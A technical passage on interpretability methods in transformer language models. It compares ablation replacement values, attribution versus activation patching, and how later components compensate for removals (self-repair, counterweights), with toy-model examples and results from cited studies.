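Replacing a component's output with zero removes everything it writes, including any constant part. This suits questions about deletion, such as what would happen if an engineer pruned the component. Zeroing D removes a constant, which pushes both scores below the fixed probe's threshold without changing the contrast. Moving the threshold to 0 would restore perfect accuracy. In a real model, zeroing a large constant could also change the contrast, because normalisation would then divide by a smaller number.

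Replacing a component's output with its average removes only what varies between prompts, so it suits measuring how much of the concept depends on the component's response to the text. Averaging D changes nothing, while averaging C causes a drop of 3, as in the earlier removal test.

A less obvious problem is that an average can be a value that later components never receive in a normal run. C writes only 3 or −3, so its average output is 0. Suppose the model also had a component that adds 10 whenever C's output is between −1 and 1. That component would never fire in the intact model, but replacing C's output with its average would trigger it on every prompt. The scores would be 16 and 12, and the fixed probe would classify every prompt as positive.

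A value from another prompt avoids this, since the model does produce it, but the result then depends on which prompt supplies the value (the donor). If the donor comes from the opposite class, C writes −3 on positive prompts and 3 on negative ones. The contrast falls by 6, twice the loss from averaging, because the swap moves C's output twice as far. Swapping A lowers the contrast by 10, to −3. A loss larger than the original contrast means only that the swap has inserted the opposite concept.

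With a random donor, half the swaps bring in a value from the same class and change nothing, while the other half cause a loss of 6. The average loss is 3, the same as from replacing C's output with its average. The two losses match only because the toy model is linear. If later components have thresholds, the average result over many donors can differ from the result of inserting one average value.

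In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) tested how much this matters for heads chosen partly by their attribution scores. They gave Pythia-410M prompts with different numbers of Bs and Cs and measured how the counts shifted its preference between two answer words. They shortlisted heads by how much each head writes along the direction that separates the two words. From the shortlist, they picked small sets that did well in both of two tests, zeroing the heads and inserting the heads' average outputs from the opposite count.

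Li and colleagues then tried eight replacement methods on the chosen sets of heads. A score of 1 meant that the count effect disappeared when the heads' outputs were replaced, and a score of 0 meant that it stayed the same size. Across the eight methods, the lowest scores for the four symbol orderings were 0.81, 0.52, 0.80 and 0.71. The heads mattered under every method, but no set stayed above the 0.85 threshold used during selection under all eight.

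### Fitted constants

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes two ways a replacement can damage a model. The replacement deletes information about the prompt, and the effect of that deletion is what the researcher wants to measure. It can also insert misleading information, which the paper calls spoofing. An opposite-class value does this by making the model treat a positive review as partly negative, and the average of C does it by triggering the extra component.

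Their method, optimal ablation, looks for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(model with output a, intact model)

Here L measures damage as the difference between the two models' predictions. Li and Janson start from the component's average output and adjust it by gradient descent to minimize L. They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant. A random replacement's expected damage is an average over the constants it is drawn from, so it can't be lower than the damage the best constant does. Any damage beyond this minimum must come from spoofing, because the best constant already deletes all the information about the prompt.

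On name completion in GPT-2 Small, spoofing seems to account for most of the damage that researchers usually measure. For the median component, replacing the output with a fitted constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 17.7% as much as using a value from a random prompt, and 33.0% as much as using an average. Among small circuits with 1,000 connections, the best one under fitted constants had 62% less error than the best one under averages.

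I would hesitate to make this the default for retention tests.

The constants depend on which components are being tested. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* applies the method by learning all the constants jointly for each circuit, so two circuits get different replacements. A constant can't carry information about whether a review is positive, but it can hold a later component in a state where the kept heads work unusually well. Researchers also need to test on prompts they didn't use to fit the constants.

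For a concept direction, researchers must decide what the constant that replaces a removed output should preserve. If they want to preserve the concept score, measured by squared error, and later components respond linearly, the best constant is the average output. If later components have thresholds, the best constant differs from the average. With the extra component that fires when C is near 0, the fitted constant would lie just outside the range from −1 to 1, and the fixed probe would keep working.

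### Removing only the part along the direction

All these methods replace a component's whole output. A concept direction allows a narrower edit, which changes only the part of the output c that lies along u:

c′ = c − (u·c − r)u

The replacement amount r can be zero, the average of u·c, or the value of u·c on another prompt. The part of the component's output orthogonal to u does not change.

Replacing only the component's part along the direction with its average isolates the effect of what the component writes there. Suppose A writes x along u and a second copy of x along a direction at right angles to u. If C reads the first copy, this narrow edit causes a drop of 5, the same as averaging all of A. If C reads the second copy, the narrow edit causes a drop of only 2, which is A's attribution score. The other 3, found by comparing the two edits, depends on information that A passes to C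 outside the concept direction.

The narrow edit misses components that help produce a concept without writing along its direction. For example, a head might move information about the word "not" to the position of an adjective, where an MLP block combines the two into negative sentiment. If the head writes nothing along the sentiment direction, the edit doesn't change the head's output, even though the head is necessary for processing "not good" correctly.

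The direction may also overlap with others. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, 20 concept directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.50, so removing one also removed part of the others. The effect remained when the experimenters first made the direction orthogonal to the other 19, a check that other studies could use. Setting the value along a direction to zero is no safer than setting a whole output to zero. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that zero along a direction need not be a meaningful point, and reports that one model produced nonsense after this kind of edit.

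Many experiments remove a direction from the whole residual stream, which tests the direction rather than the components that write it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment that removed a direction at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers could have rewritten it if it had been removed at only one. A test of particular components should let later layers rewrite the direction, since their response is part of the total effect.

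Removing a direction doesn't always weaken the concept. *Geometric Evolution Maps* includes only cases where removal reduced the separation between classes in its comparison with random directions. This excludes most of the concepts in GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium, where removal often increased the separation.

### How far the scores move

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared values from other prompts with random noise. Miller and colleagues examined a wider range of choices in 2024. They listed six decisions in a circuit test, including the replacement value, the tokens it applies to, and whether it replaces a component's output everywhere or only along particular connections. No two of the seven studies they compared made the same choices on all six.

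They then retested the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 Small, which had recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name in the original test. Replacing removed outputs with values from other prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and replacing outputs at every token lowered the scores further. Replacing connections at the specified tokens, which best matches what the circuit's discoverers had proposed, gave a median score well over 100%.

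The score also depended on how many prompts were averaged. Miller and colleagues reproduced the 87% with averages over about four prompts, and larger samples gave higher scores. They suspect that an average over a few prompts still pushes the model toward particular wrong names, while a larger one only removes the information.

A tiny transformer with a known program shows why no single replacement is correct. The model computes what fraction of the characters so far are x. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same on every prompt. The connection needs to be in the circuit if its value is replaced with zero, which destroys that information, but not if it is replaced with the value from another prompt, which preserves it. An earlier study penalized three search methods for missing such connections, although the methods used values from other prompts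 and the answer key assumed zeros. All three scored perfectly once Miller and colleagues made the replacements match and had every method rank connections.

Later work found that the choice of replacement can also change a study's conclusion. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits did slightly better on the group of inputs used to find them, which could suggest that they had specialised. This advantage was statistically significant in every model when removed outputs were replaced with values from other prompts, but in none when they were replaced with averages, and it disappeared when they were replaced with zeros.

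### Which prompts the average comes from

For a name-completion circuit, Miller and colleagues recommend replacing removed outputs with zeros if the circuit should include the decision to output a name, and with averages if it takes that decision as given. In an online discussion, they accepted a reader's correction that "mean ablation" must specify the dataset used for the average. An average over general web text would remove the information that a name comes next about as thoroughly as zeros would.

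*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) shows how much the dataset can matter. Gao and Gao studied how Qwen3-4B-Base learns to label sentences from a dozen examples in its prompt, with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. They kept 67 named heads and replaced the output of every other head at the final token.

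When averages over ordinary text replaced the other heads' outputs, the named heads preserved none of the margin. It fell from 0.55 to −0.88 for labels like "foo" and from 1.13 to −0.79 for rarer invented words like "zorp". Keeping random heads, or no heads at all, did no worse overall. These averages were 2.5 times further from the heads' real outputs than averages over the task's own prompts, and Gao and Gao think the replacements put the stream into a state that the late layers had never received as input. A score of zero here is therefore weak evidence about the named heads, because the test couldn't distinguish any set of heads from any other.

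The result was different when the references were matched to the task and the label pair. These tests used a larger set of 79 heads. The table shows the change from the intact margin.

| Heads kept | Replacement | "foo" labels | "zorp" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 named | Matched average | −0.22 | −0.26 |
| 79 named | Value from a matched prompt | −0.28 | −0.47 |
| Random set | Value from a matched prompt | −0.65 | −0.98 |
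| None | Value from a matched prompt | −0.69 | −0.95 |

The named heads therefore kept 60% and 77% of the two margins when matched averages replaced the removed outputs, and about 49% and 59% when values from matched prompts did. A larger set of 189 heads raised the margin far above the intact model's. This shows that the set, like the toy set without E, leaves out heads that lower the margin, although Gao and Gao treat the result as a sign of completeness.

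Their first attempt at matching went wrong because they took replacement values from the next prompt in the file, and the dataset stored each prompt several times in a row with different labels. For the "foo" prompts, the next prompt was the same text with another pair of invented labels, so the replaced heads still carried evidence for the right answer. The 79 heads seemed to outperform the intact model by 0.49, but with a properly matched donor they fell short of it by 0.28. In another dataset, the next prompt had the labels swapped, so the same mistake inserted evidence for the wrong answer.

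### Replacements that favour the wrong circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that the choice of replacement can change which of two circuits scores higher. The components in a circuit receive some of their inputs from replaced components, so they compute under different conditions than in the intact model. Geng, Zhang and colleagues call this context distortion.

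Each comparison is between two circuits with the same number of parts. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely its output probabilities match the model's on 100 prompts. Its behaviour is measured on another 100 prompts, usually as how often it gives the same answer as the model. A pair is misranked if the circuit with higher faithfulness has worse behaviour.

Across circuits from four automated search methods on four language-model tasks, faithfulness misranked 18.0% of pairs of circuits when the replacements came from other prompts, 27.6% when they were averages, and 41.2% when they were zeros. With replacements from other prompts, the rate ranged from 13.2% to 24.4% depending on the search method.

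Geng and colleagues also judged the circuits by a retention test, measuring behaviour with everything outside the circuit replaced by values from other prompts. "Worse" therefore means worse under that replacement, which favours faithfulness scores based on the same replacement. The rise from 18.0% to 41.2% doesn't show that zeros are less accurate in general. The 18.0% is harder to dismiss because both measurements used the same kind of replacement, but the mistakes it reflects were mostly small. Choosing the wrong circuit lowered agreement by an average of 0.87 to 1.96 percentage points, or one or two prompts in a hundred.

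Errors were larger for circuits built by swapping parts in and out of known ones. On a task that involves completing a range of years, replacing outputs with zeros misranked 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points, while using values from other prompts misranked 4.4%. On name completion, using averages misranked 24.7% and using zeros 19.5%, so the safest replacement depends on the task.

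To test whether context distortion caused the errors, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts. They restored the intact model's signals on some connections outside the circuits, trying up to 50 random selections per pair. In 96 cases, at least one selection reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

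This is good evidence that the replaced inputs influenced these rankings. It is weaker evidence that restoring normal signals identifies the better circuit, because the procedure allowed many attempts and, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, a restored signal can supply information that the circuit wouldn't compute itself. Applying the same restorations to correctly ranked pairs would show how often they introduce errors.

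### What to report

A paper that tests the components behind a concept direction should report enough for a reader to rebuild the replacement:

- the value, and for a fitted constant, the quantity it was meant to preserve
- the prompts behind it, with their number, class balance and any overlap with the test prompts
- the rule for pairing each prompt with a donor
- the tokens, and the exact point in the computation, where the edit applies
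- the results for an empty set and a matched random set under the same replacement
- the contrast as well as the accuracy of any fixed probe

Naganna and colleagues specify their averages well. They computed a separate average for each token position from arithmetic problems outside the test set, and aligned prompts of different lengths by counting back from the final token. *Gathered, Not Admitted* adds another precaution by leaving the prompt under test out of its own average.

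A small coding choice about where to apply the edit can change which components it removes. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes existing code that was supposed to zero one GPT-2 head but instead zeroed a slice of the attention block's final output. That output already mixes all the block's heads, so the code removed part of every head's contribution. The choice between removing components and removing connections can matter just as much. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, larger models kept 35–90% accuracy when the experimenters zeroed whole source components, but at most 0.5% when they zeroed individual connections.

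It also helps to report how unusual the altered activations are. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that even edits along a single average direction produce activations unlike natural ones, although this doesn't by itself make a result wrong. Nadaf's software measures the distance from a component's normal outputs, adjusted for how much they vary, and flags anything above 2. That threshold suits a single number, but a typical natural activation vector with 768 entries is about 28 from the average by the same formula, so researchers should set the threshold from activations in unedited runs.

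Stating which replacement was used doesn't remove the need for a second test with a different one. For a concept direction, a class-balanced average and a value from the opposite class make a useful pair, because in a linear model the second should cause exactly twice as large a drop as the first. A ratio far from two is a sign that later components respond to the replacement in a way that the attribution scores can't capture.

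## Why the highest-scoring components often have small effects

Even with a well-chosen replacement value, removing the top-ranked components often changes very little. In *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026), removing the six highest-scoring heads lowered a classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by only 0.014. Other components sometimes compensate for a removal, but high scores can be misleading even in a model where no component compensates.

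### Attribution and patching in two reward models

Nadaf compared attribution scores directly with patching effects in reward models. A reward model grades a reply by taking the dot product of the final token's stream h with a fixed vector of output weights w, then adding a constant b. The grade therefore splits in the same way as a concept score:

reward = w·h + b = w·e + Σ w·c + b

Here e is the embedding, and each c is the output of an attention layer or an MLP block. Nadaf treats the final normalisation as part of w.

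The two models, Skywork and ArmoRM, each have 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, for a total of 64 sublayers (one attention layer and one MLP block per layer). ArmoRM grades replies on 19 objectives, so Nadaf used the average of its 19 directions as w. To measure patching effects, Nadaf ran each model on the better of two replies, replaced one sublayer's outputs with those from the worse reply, and recorded the change in the reward. The table gives the rank correlation between the absolute attribution scores and the absolute changes in reward, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

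| Model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | 0.125 | 0.075 | −0.027 |

In Skywork, sublayers with higher scores tended to have smaller patching effects. The top three on the helpfulness pair show how much the rankings differ. Layers are numbered from 0 to 31, and values are in units of reward.

| Rank | By attribution | By patching |
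|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP 31 (5.60) | MLP 0 (30.31) |
| 2 | MLP 30 (1.90) | MLP 1 (11.53) |
| 3 | MLP 29 (0.91) | Attention 0 (6.09) |

The last three MLP blocks lead the attribution ranking but had patching effects near zero. Their scores were high across many pairs of replies. In both models, MLP 31 was among the ten highest-scoring sublayers on at least 192 of 200 pairs in each of the three categories. This consistency is weak evidence of causal importance, because very stable rankings can be among the least causally valid.

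Nadaf concludes that attribution does not predict causal importance in these models, and suggests that parallel paths compensate for a missing late block while nothing can replace the early ones. The evidence is weak because each correlation comes from a single pair of replies, and a few extreme sublayers can change the result. For ArmoRM on correctness, the rank correlation was 0.125, but the ordinary correlation between the values was 0.42. Patching a whole sublayer also combines the effects of all its heads or neurons, which may oppose each other.

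The large early effects probably reflect general damage. On helpfulness pairs, Skywork's rewards for the two replies differed by 6.4 on average, so a swap that only turned the good reply into the bad one should change the reward by about that much. Replacing the output of MLP 0 changed it by 30.31. The swap gives each token the MLP output for the token at the same position in the other reply, so later layers receive a mixture of two unrelated texts.

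Compensation also can't explain the near-zero effect of MLP 31, because only the final normalisation and the output weights come after it. Swapping its output at the final token should change the reward by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two replies. Those contributions may have been nearly the same, or the swap may never have reached the final token. When the replies differ in length, Nadaf's library copies activations only across the positions they share. If the better reply is longer, its final token keeps its own values, and swapping MLP 31's output doesn't change the reward, however much its contributions differ.

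### Constant outputs

A component can score highly on every prompt without responding to the concept, as D does in the toy model.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, found components like D in GPT-2 Small. They traced the credit for name completion back through the model, then did the same for control prompts in which no name appears twice. Heads in layers 2 to 6 that earlier experiments had linked to the task appeared among the contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the control prompts. Components in layer 0 appeared about as often on both sets of prompts. Chen and colleagues compare these layer 0 components to a bias term, and note that this diagnosis needs matched control prompts, which some tasks don't have.

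Splitting the contrast removes such constants only if the two groups of prompts match in other respects. If the negative reviews are longer than the positive ones, a component that responds to length will also have a share of the contrast.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) give another example in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*. They studied a head in the first layer of a four-layer model whose output happens to point towards certain words, including "bottom". When they gave the model a sentence about a cupboard that ends "either on the top or on the", direct attribution credited the head with favouring "bottom" over "top". They then replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, and its score barely changed, so the head could not have been using the sentence to choose the word. The same replacement strongly affected the scores of other high-scoring heads.

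### Opposing writes

The head's output also mostly disappears before it reaches the end of the model. Janiak and colleagues traced this to six heads in the third layer that read the output and write in the opposite direction. When they stopped those heads from reading it, 91% of the output was still in the stream after the third layer's attention, compared with 12% normally.

E does this to C in the toy model, so removing C reduces the contrast by less than C's score. If E wrote −C instead of −C/2, C would still have the highest score, 6, but removing it would not change the contrast because E's opposing contribution would disappear too.

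Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found the same arrangement in four larger models (7 to 9 billion parameters) that judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons account for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. They then examined 81 later directions (such as neurons' write vectors) whose weights favour or oppose words for truth and falsity. As the main neurons' signal grew stronger, 52 of these directions pushed more against the verdict, 16 pushed more in favour of it, and 13 showed no reliable response. The proportions apply only to directions chosen for their link to those words, but they show that opposition can be common even in the intact model.

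### Relays and sources

C is also credited with information that it only passes on from A, so it retains none of the contrast when kept alone. This doesn't make its removal effect small. If E were absent, removing C would reduce the contrast by the full 6, so a relay can be necessary for a concept that it can't produce alone.

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) studied prompts whose worked examples contradict each other. It used direct attribution to find late heads that are susceptible to the misleading examples. Removing certain other heads, which the paper calls vulnerability heads, significantly reduced the late heads' susceptibility scores. Part of what direct attribution credits to the late heads therefore depends on the vulnerability heads.

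A has the opposite problem, because its score is smaller than its removal effect. If A wrote its signal at right angles to the concept direction and C read it there, A would score zero even though C depended on it entirely. Components like A make the top-ranked ones look weak by comparison, because they have the largest effects but rank near the bottom. They may account for part of the disagreement in Nadaf's results, although the damage from patching early layers makes it hard to tell how much.

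### Normalisation

Normalisation rescales what later components read, and it can also make a component's effect small when the target is a normalised score. Suppose the stream is (30, 4) on positive prompts and (−30, 4) on negative ones, with the first entry along the concept direction. Dividing each stream by its length gives a contrast of 1.98. If one component supplies half of the first entry and we freeze the divisor, that component is credited with 0.99, half the contrast. But if we remove it and recompute the divisor, the contrast falls by only 0.05, because the remaining stream still points almost entirely along the concept direction.

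### Gradients and single patches

Two other ways of ranking components take later responses into account. Gradient-based attribution, or attribution patching, estimates the effect of changing a component's output from a to a′ as

score = (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

where m is the readout and ∂m/∂a is its rate of change as the output changes, including the responses of all later components. Patching one component at a time makes the replacement and measures m directly. The table shows how well each method deals with the problems above.

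| Problem | Direct projection | Gradient | Single patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant output (D) | Corrects it on the contrast | Corrects it with a matched a′ | Corrects it with a matched a′ |
| Relay (C) | Doesn't credit the source | Credits source and relay | Credits source and relay |
| Early source (A) | Misses indirect effects | Includes them approximately | Includes them |
| Opposing writes (E) | Ignores the response | Includes it approximately | Includes it |
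| Normalisation | Misses it with a frozen divisor | Reliable for small changes | Includes it |

In the toy model, the gradient gives exactly the same results as patching because every component responds linearly. Nonlinear responses cause errors in the gradient estimate. For example, if a later component writes the square of a, reducing a from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 1, but the gradient at a = 1 predicts a drop of 2.

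*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two ways in which gradients miss important components. An attention weight can be so close to 0 or 1 that a small change in its inputs barely affects it, although fully replacing them would change it greatly. Direct and indirect effects can also nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1, but overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% reduces the estimated total to 0.1.

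The errors can be large in practice. In Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, the average error on the five most important components was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by patching but 27th by gradient. Zhang and Wang's correction adds a second-order term:

½ (a′ − a)ᵀ H (a′ − a)

H contains the second derivatives of m, which describe how the gradient changes. In the squaring example, the term adds 1 to the predicted change of −2, which gives the correct −1. It raised the GPT-2 head's rank to 12th. It can also overshoot when the replacement is far from the original output. On name completion in Pythia-410M, applying the correction once raised the error from 22% to 47%, but splitting the change into five steps lowered it to 18%.

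Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how later layers respond rather than to curvature at the component itself. Baroni and colleagues found that gradient-based attribution was no more accurate in their copy of GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm, so normalisation doesn't seem to be the main reason the gradient is inaccurate.

Gradient size alone is a less dependable guide because it ignores how far the output moves. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) compared gradient size with the effect of removing components in transformers trained to reverse or sort sequences. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.72 for reversal and 0.27 for sorting, and in one run it was −0.18.

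Patching a single component measures its total effect exactly for the chosen replacement, but doesn't show which components work together. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) patched the components of a model that finds formulas to fit data and ranked them by their individual effects. It then started with every component patched and restored them in that order. Restoring the first 50 did not improve performance. One likely reason is that some high-ranking components depended on others that were still patched, as C depends on A.

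### When attribution is the right tool

The strongest practical argument for direct attribution is its speed. For one pair of replies, Nadaf's library took about 10 seconds to compute attribution scores and 30 minutes to patch all 64 sublayers. The gap is far larger for neurons. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron outputs for a 1,024-token prompt in a model with 70 billion parameters, and patching each one requires a separate run. Gradient-based attribution scores them all with two forward passes and one backward pass. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend using it to shortlist components and then patching the top ones.

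Li and colleagues took a similar approach with direct attribution in Pythia-410M. They kept the 192 highest-scoring of 384 heads, narrowed these to 48 by testing each one, and searched for sets of up to 12 that worked well together. Removing the final sets eliminated 66–92% of the effect of the symbol counts, compared with 2–7% for random heads from the same layers. But attribution ruled out only half the heads, so the later interventions did most of the selection.

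Li and colleagues also prove a bound that shows when attribution scores predict the result of a removal:

|loss − sum of attribution scores| ≤ ε

Here ε bounds the combined error from normalisation and later responses. If ε is small, removing a set of components can eliminate nearly all of a contrast only if their scores add up to about the size of that contrast. If the total is much larger, the removal should overshoot. The theorem doesn't show that ε is small in any particular model, so researchers still have to measure it.

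The error should be smallest near the readout. McGrath and colleagues found that direct attribution and removal effects disagreed in most layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, but not in the late ones. This is another reason to suspect that Nadaf's patching procedure caused the near-zero effects of the last MLP blocks. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) checked attribution for neurons in MLP 10 by patching only their direct paths to the output. The two methods' results differed only in magnitude.

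Attribution can also be better than patching for finding which components write the result. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* argues that patching is misleading when a model first detects a conflict and then resolves it. Replacing the detecting heads' outputs with values from a prompt without a conflict leaves nothing to resolve, so those heads appear to do the resolving. Their effect is real, because the later heads depend on them. Patching therefore finds both kinds of head, while direct attribution finds the ones that write the answer.

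A low correlation over all components can also make a ranking look worse than it is. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which passes credit backwards from an output logit, compared its scores with patching effects for 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The rank correlation was only 0.39, but about 900 of the heads had negligible effects, so noise could easily change their order. Agreement at the top of the ranking matters more when choosing components for a removal test.

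Scores can also predict removal effects well if they measure how strongly later components read an output. Chen and colleagues computed such scores for Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, without any interventions. They then subtracted selected components' outputs from the inputs of later attention or MLP layers and measured how much worse the models predicted text. Within layers, the rank correlation between the scores and this drop in performance was 0.72 to 0.96. They chose components across the full range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. Their scores also measure importance for predicting text in general, so a component that writes only sentiment could rank far below one used in every task.

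## How other components compensate for a removal

Component C in the toy model has an attribution score of 6, but removing it costs only 3 because E's opposition disappears with it. Compensation is the gap between these two numbers:

compensation = direct effect removed − observed loss

This gives 3 for C, 0 for B and −3 for A, which supplies C's input. Rushing and Nanda (2024) use the same accounting for logits in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They call a negative result for a helpful component "downstream breakage", since later components do worse without it. These figures are net totals, so A's −3 combines a loss of 6 from C with a gain of 3 from E.

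A different mechanism could produce the same compensation for C. Suppose we replace E with a backup, G, that writes nothing while C's signal is present at any strength and 1.5x once it has gone. Removing C again costs 3 instead of 6, although nothing opposed C in the intact model. McGrath and colleagues describe these two patterns as erasure and self-repair. Removing C completely can't tell them apart, but halving its output can:

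| Later component | Intact contrast | C halved | C removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, which always opposes C | 7 | 5.5 | 4 |
| G, which starts when C has gone | 10 | 7 | 7 |

With E, half the removal causes half the loss. With G, it causes all of it.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then recalculated how much each later layer wrote towards the model's original answer. In their examples, a later attention layer wrote more towards the answer, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks that normally lowered the answer's logit also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

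Researchers had suspected that models learn such backups from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model without dropout and it has backups too, so there must be another cause.

Rushing and Nanda tested for this compensation by removing single attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary text. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where it wrote most strongly towards the correct next token. Later components partly compensated for the removal of many heads in the later layers, but the amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the effect removed.

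Some of this compensation came from the final normalisation. If S is the divisor in the intact run and S′ the divisor after the removal, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

when no other component responds. Suppose the original logit is 10, the removed head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51, so it falls by only 0.31. The smaller divisor has amplified everything that remains in the stream. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restored about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this as a rough guide because they had to cap extreme values. A concept score in the raw stream has no final divisor, so it avoids this effect.

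Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the compensation to a small number of neurons that behave like E. On over 40% of the tokens they examined in Llama-7B, the single most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP block restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The helpful neurons changed with the prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. They concluded that compensation was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

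### Removal as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have such a response, which is present even before any component is removed. In the true/false experiments described in the previous section, they varied the signal from each model's one or two main neurons, which they call the core, instead of only deleting it.

Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. If a core neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, their midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2. The dose λ sets the activation to

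a(λ) = m + λ(a − m)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the partner's value.

Every replacement value corresponds to a dose, though researchers usually don't choose the dose directly. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 3. Setting the activation to zero gives a dose of (0 − 3)/(5 − 3), or −1.5, on the true statement, which pushes the signal past that of the false statement. On the false statement the dose is +1.5, which strengthens the "false" signal. In a linear model these errors cancel in the contrast, but they can badly distort results on single prompts. Replacing the activation with an average works better overall, but when a pair's two activations are close together, the average can differ from both by many times the gap between them. Ahmad and colleagues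 found that averages gave doses as large as 5.1.

To measure how a later direction r responds (a neuron's write vector, for example), they nested one intervention inside another:

1. Set the core to dose λ and let the rest of the model respond.
2. Record the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the right verdict words minus that of the wrong ones.
3. In the same altered model, replace r's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core also has dose λ.
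4. Record the margin again. The fall from step 2 is r's contribution, E_r(λ).

The core is equally altered in both measurements, so the damage from altering it cancels. A positive contribution means that r supports the right verdict at that dose. Ahmad and colleagues found that the contributions roughly follow a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

The intercept own_r is what r contributes without the core's signal, and the slope γ_r is how strongly r responds to that signal. (E_r is a contribution and is unrelated to the toy component E.) If C is the core of the toy model, component E has an intercept of 0 and a slope of −3. It contributes −3 at full dose and nothing at dose 0, and this difference accounts for all the compensation.

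The slope is reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 later directions. Of these, 52 have a negative slope, meaning they push more against the verdict as the core's signal grows. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. The other 16 have a positive slope. One counterweight in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has an intercept of −1.79 and a slope of −1.16, so it contributes about −2.95 in the intact model and −1.79 at dose 0. Neutralising the core therefore reduces this neuron's push against the verdict by 1.16 and leaves the other 1.79 in place.

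### How well the evidence supports the line

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the results at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested its predictions at doses of ½ and −½. The lines explained 65–91% of the variation in the new results, depending on the model, with a typical error of 9% of a direction's range.

This is good evidence that the average response is gradual, but weaker evidence that it follows a straight line. The new doses lie between the old ones. A curve through the original three points predicted the responses at the new doses with about a sixth of the straight line's squared error, although the curvature was small. The results are averages over hundreds of pairs of statements, so they could look gradual even if a component switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair. Plotting the response for individual pairs would help rule this out.

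For each direction, Ahmad and colleagues also measured how well the weights that read the stream align with what the core writes. Directions with stronger alignment tended to have slopes that were larger in magnitude, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. However, alignment doesn't predict the slopes' sign, and it tracks the direction's contribution in the intact model about as closely, so it may not be specific to the response.

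Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three directions checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's larger estimate, because deleting an output tends to shrink the residual stream, while replacing it with an opposing signal may not.

A repeat of the experiment on name completion in GPT-2 Small used heads that earlier researchers had identified. Seven of the ten heads that could respond to the core followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, which suppresses words the model is about to predict, had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest.

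These results cover a narrow range of cases. The main experiment uses one true/false task, reads the answer at one token, and tests only directions chosen for their link to words for truth and falsity. The law also holds only for doses from −1 to 1, because most responses level off beyond that range.

### Opposition or backup

If the compensation comes from a component such as E that was already opposing C in the intact model, the removal test correctly measures C's net effect. In the toy model that effect is 3, and the attribution score of 6 is misleading. An explanation of the contrast should then include E, and researchers could look for components like E without removing anything. If the compensation comes from a backup such as G, C does contribute 6 in the intact model, and the removal test understates that contribution.

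A negative slope alone doesn't show which of these is happening. One direction in Mistral-7B-Instruct has an intercept of 0.30 and a slope of −0.08. It supports the right verdict by about 0.22 in the intact model and by 0.30 when the core is neutral. Ahmad and colleagues count it as a counterweight, but it behaves like a helper whose contribution grows as the core's shrinks.

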